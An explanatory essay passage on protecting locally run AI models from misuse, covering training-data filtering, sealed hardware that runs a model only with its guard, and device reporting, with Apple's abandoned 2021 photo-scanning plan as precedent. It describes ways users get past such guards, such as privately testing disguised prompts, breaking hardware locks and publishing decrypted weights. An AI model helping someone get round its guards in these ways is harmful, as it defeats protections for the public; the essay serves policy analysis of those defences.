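The UK AI Security Institute, working with the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on other tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so the computation required is not the main obstacle.

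The results of filtering vary greatly by subject. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one in which it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It is unclear whether a developer could remove knowledge of how to attack computers without removing knowledge of how to defend them. Filtering seems unworkable for fraud and propaganda, because writing a persuasive scam takes the same skill as writing a persuasive business letter.

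Filtering may also make a model less helpful to honest users, such as biology students, because the low-compute filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The developer may discover a mistake in the filter only after a long and expensive training run. Researchers don't know how much dangerous information a model can infer from the harmless texts that remain. A user who has a dangerous document can also paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain it.

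Even where filtering works, it can't replace monitoring. It makes a model less useful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, but it doesn't alert anyone that this person asked. This matters little for a model whose conversations nobody can monitor anyway, and filtering has the advantage that nobody has to read what users write. It is therefore the best-supported safeguard against biological weapons for open-weight models, though it is weak against most other misuse.

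### Hardware that runs the model only with its guard

On a provider's servers, sealed hardware protects customers' conversations from the provider. On a personal machine, it would protect the guard from the machine's owner. Such a system could work like this:

1. The developer publishes the weights only in encrypted form.
2. The user's processor loads the guard and the program that runs the model into its protected area, and sends the developer signed proof of what it has loaded.
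3. The developer's server checks the proof and sends the decryption key only if the guard is present and unaltered.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Every prompt and output then has to pass through the guard.

The user could still delete the guard, but the model would then stop running. Conversations could stay on the machine, because the developer needs only the proof. Game consoles use a similar lock to block software the manufacturer hasn't approved.

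Parts of this already work on phones. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system that runs a language model inside TrustZone, the protected area of many phone processors. *FlexServe* (2026) describes another design for running models in isolation, and explains that isolation is needed because phone operating systems contain so much code that attackers can usually find flaws, and because both the weights and the user's data are worth stealing. These systems defend a model against theft. Using one to enforce a guard would be harder, because the attacker would be the phone's owner, who has unlimited time with the device.

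Locking encrypted model weights to a phone's hardware has a serious weakness, because the owner has physical access to the phone. Researchers needed such access to extract keys from protected server processors. One successful attacker can also defeat the lock for everyone by publishing the decrypted weights. If 1,000 skilled people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking it, the probability that at least one would succeed would be more than 99.99% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

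A user could also get past the guard without breaking the hardware, by testing thousands of disguised prompts in private until one worked, with no account that could be suspended. The program could lock itself after too many flags, but that would also lock out a novelist or a nurse whose harmless questions kept triggering the guard. They could appeal only by sending their conversations to the developer.

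A model locked in this way is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Users couldn't adapt it to their work, and researchers couldn't examine it without the developer's permission. The developer could refuse keys to people in a particular country or change the guard's rules without asking. Sokhansanj suggests "configurable safe computing environments" for local AI. An environment configured by the owner would suit the school well, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wanted to misuse the model.

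Sealed hardware might still make sense for a company that would otherwise offer its model only through an API. Some customers could run the model locally and keep their conversations private, and the company would lose less control than if it published the weights. Sealed hardware doesn't restrict the open-weight models people have already downloaded, and anyone planning misuse can use one of those instead.

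### Should a device report its owner?

The main precedent for a device that reports its owner is a plan Apple announced in August 2021. Apple wanted to find known child sexual abuse images among photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies checked for such images on their servers, but Apple proposed to do the matching on the user's phone.

Under Apple's plan, the phone would compute each photo's hash before uploading it and compare the hash with a list from child protection organisations. Apple said it would use only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied. The phone would attach an encrypted result to each photo, and the user would not know whether the photo had matched. Apple could decrypt the results only after about 30 matches from one account. An employee would then check the images and, if the matches were correct,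 Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

Supporters said this was more private than scanning on a server, because Apple would learn nothing about people with fewer than 30 matches. It might also let Apple encrypt stored photos so that even Apple couldn't open them, without giving abusers a safe place to keep their collections. Child protection groups added that the children in these images also have a right to privacy, which people violate each time they share the images. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at the UK's signals intelligence agency and its cybersecurity arm, argued in 2022 that scanning on devices could be safe in many situations.

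Critics objected to a phone that searches its owner's files on behalf of someone else. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, warning that once the software was on every phone, a government could demand that Apple add political images to the list. Apple promised to refuse, but it has to obey the law in the countries where it sells phones. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), 14 computer security experts, including Harold Abelson and Ross Anderson, argued that such scanning creates new openings for attackers and that nobody can reliably confine it to one purpose.

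Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted an early version of the hashing software from iPhones and produced two different images with the same hash. Someone could use this method to send a victim innocent-looking pictures that match the list. Apple replied that the final version would be different and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it told campaigners, much as its critics had argued, that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

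The critics' most convincing argument against Apple's system was that the phone's owner could not see the list, and a court or government could change what Apple had to put on it. This would be a problem even if Apple's carefully designed safeguards had no flaws. The same concern applies to a guard model that reports to a developer. With gpt-oss-safeguard, changing the target from bomb-making to protest would take one new paragraph in the policy.

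Reporting what people ask a local model would be harder to defend than Apple's plan in other ways. Apple would have checked only photos being uploaded to its servers, so users could avoid the check by not uploading them. Prompts to a local model aren't sent anywhere. Apple was also looking for copies of particular images that people had already judged illegal, while a guard has to interpret new text that is usually legal in itself.

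A threshold of 30 matches would protect users much less at a guard's error rate. Someone who sends 40 harmless prompts a day would reach it in about two and a half weeks if the guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of them, as HaloGuard did in its developer's tests. At the 0.61% rate in Microsoft's tests, it would take about four months. Almost everyone who used the model regularly would eventually cross the threshold.

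The case for reporting is strongest for biological weapons, where many false alarms may be worth accepting. But the people most worth catching could turn off the reports, disconnect the computer or use a model without a guard. Unless sealed hardware became secure and universal, a reporting rule would mainly expose people who didn't know about it or had no reason to think their questions would look suspicious.
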